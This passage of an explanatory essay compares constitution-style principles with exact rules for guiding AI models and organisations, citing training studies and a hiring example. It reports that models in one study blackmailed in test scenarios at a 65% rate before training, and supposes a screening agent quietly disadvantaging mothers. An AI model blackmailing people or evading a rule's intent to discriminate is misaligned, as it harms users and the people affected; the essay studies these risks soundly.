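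The advice covered many subjects, but it was specific. Each conversation described a particular person's dilemma, and a Claude model rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The experiment therefore supports detailed reasoning about varied situations, but not a bare instruction to "be ethical".

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't fully understand why such documents help, and they tested only Anthropic's models in a limited set of situations.

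Newer results are mixed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a smaller model the same five rules with and without reasons and found little difference, though they trained each version only once. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the choice of constitution had little effect on benchmark scores, but a model trained on principles drawn from people's stated reasons and values put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

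### Checking conduct and handling new cases

These studies suggest that exact harm statements and general reasons are useful for different tasks. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to screen applicants and tells it not to demand more documents from women than from men with equivalent CVs. An auditor can count the requests to see whether the agent obeyed. But the agent might offer mothers only interview times that clash with the end of the school day, which the rule doesn't cover. An agent that had learned why unequal obstacles are unfair might avoid this too. To check, the auditor would need an exact description of the new harm and a way to test for it.

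Developers may be able to combine general and specific rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to reason about whatever principles it receives, by giving it random selections from a large pool. The researchers tested the model on principles it had never seen. An employer could give such a model an exact rule about hiring without retraining it. The model also writes out how it compared its draft with each principle, so an auditor could look for where it misread the rule.

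### From models to organisations

Morley and colleagues were writing about people and organisations, which limits the comparison with models. Training changes a model directly, through thousands of examples, while an employee may read a guideline once. The closest human equivalent to Kutasov and colleagues' training is probably a long professional education, which defenders of principles credit with making "do no harm" part of how doctors think.

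The models in these experiments also had no repair bills, shareholders or lawsuits, so the results can't show how often an organisation chooses a generic response because it is cheaper.

Organisations can also have better ways to deal with vague wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (He et al., 2026) explains that a judge faced with an ambiguous term would normally compare definitions, weigh the policy considerations and justify a choice, which other courts can review. The paper argues that the value of a broad standard depends on such protections, which the training of AI models largely lacks. A company with a strong, independent review board might therefore manage with vaguer rules than a model developer could. If each team interprets the company's guidelines alone, however, staff have little more protection against misreading them than the models do.

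The findings about the texts themselves are easier to apply to people. If five models disagree about what a rule against discrimination requires, employees may well disagree too, although models can also misread things that people find obvious. An organisation could test a draft guideline by asking several employees to apply it separately to the same hiring cases. Where their answers differ, the organisation can add an example or decide what it meant before anyone has to rely on the rule.
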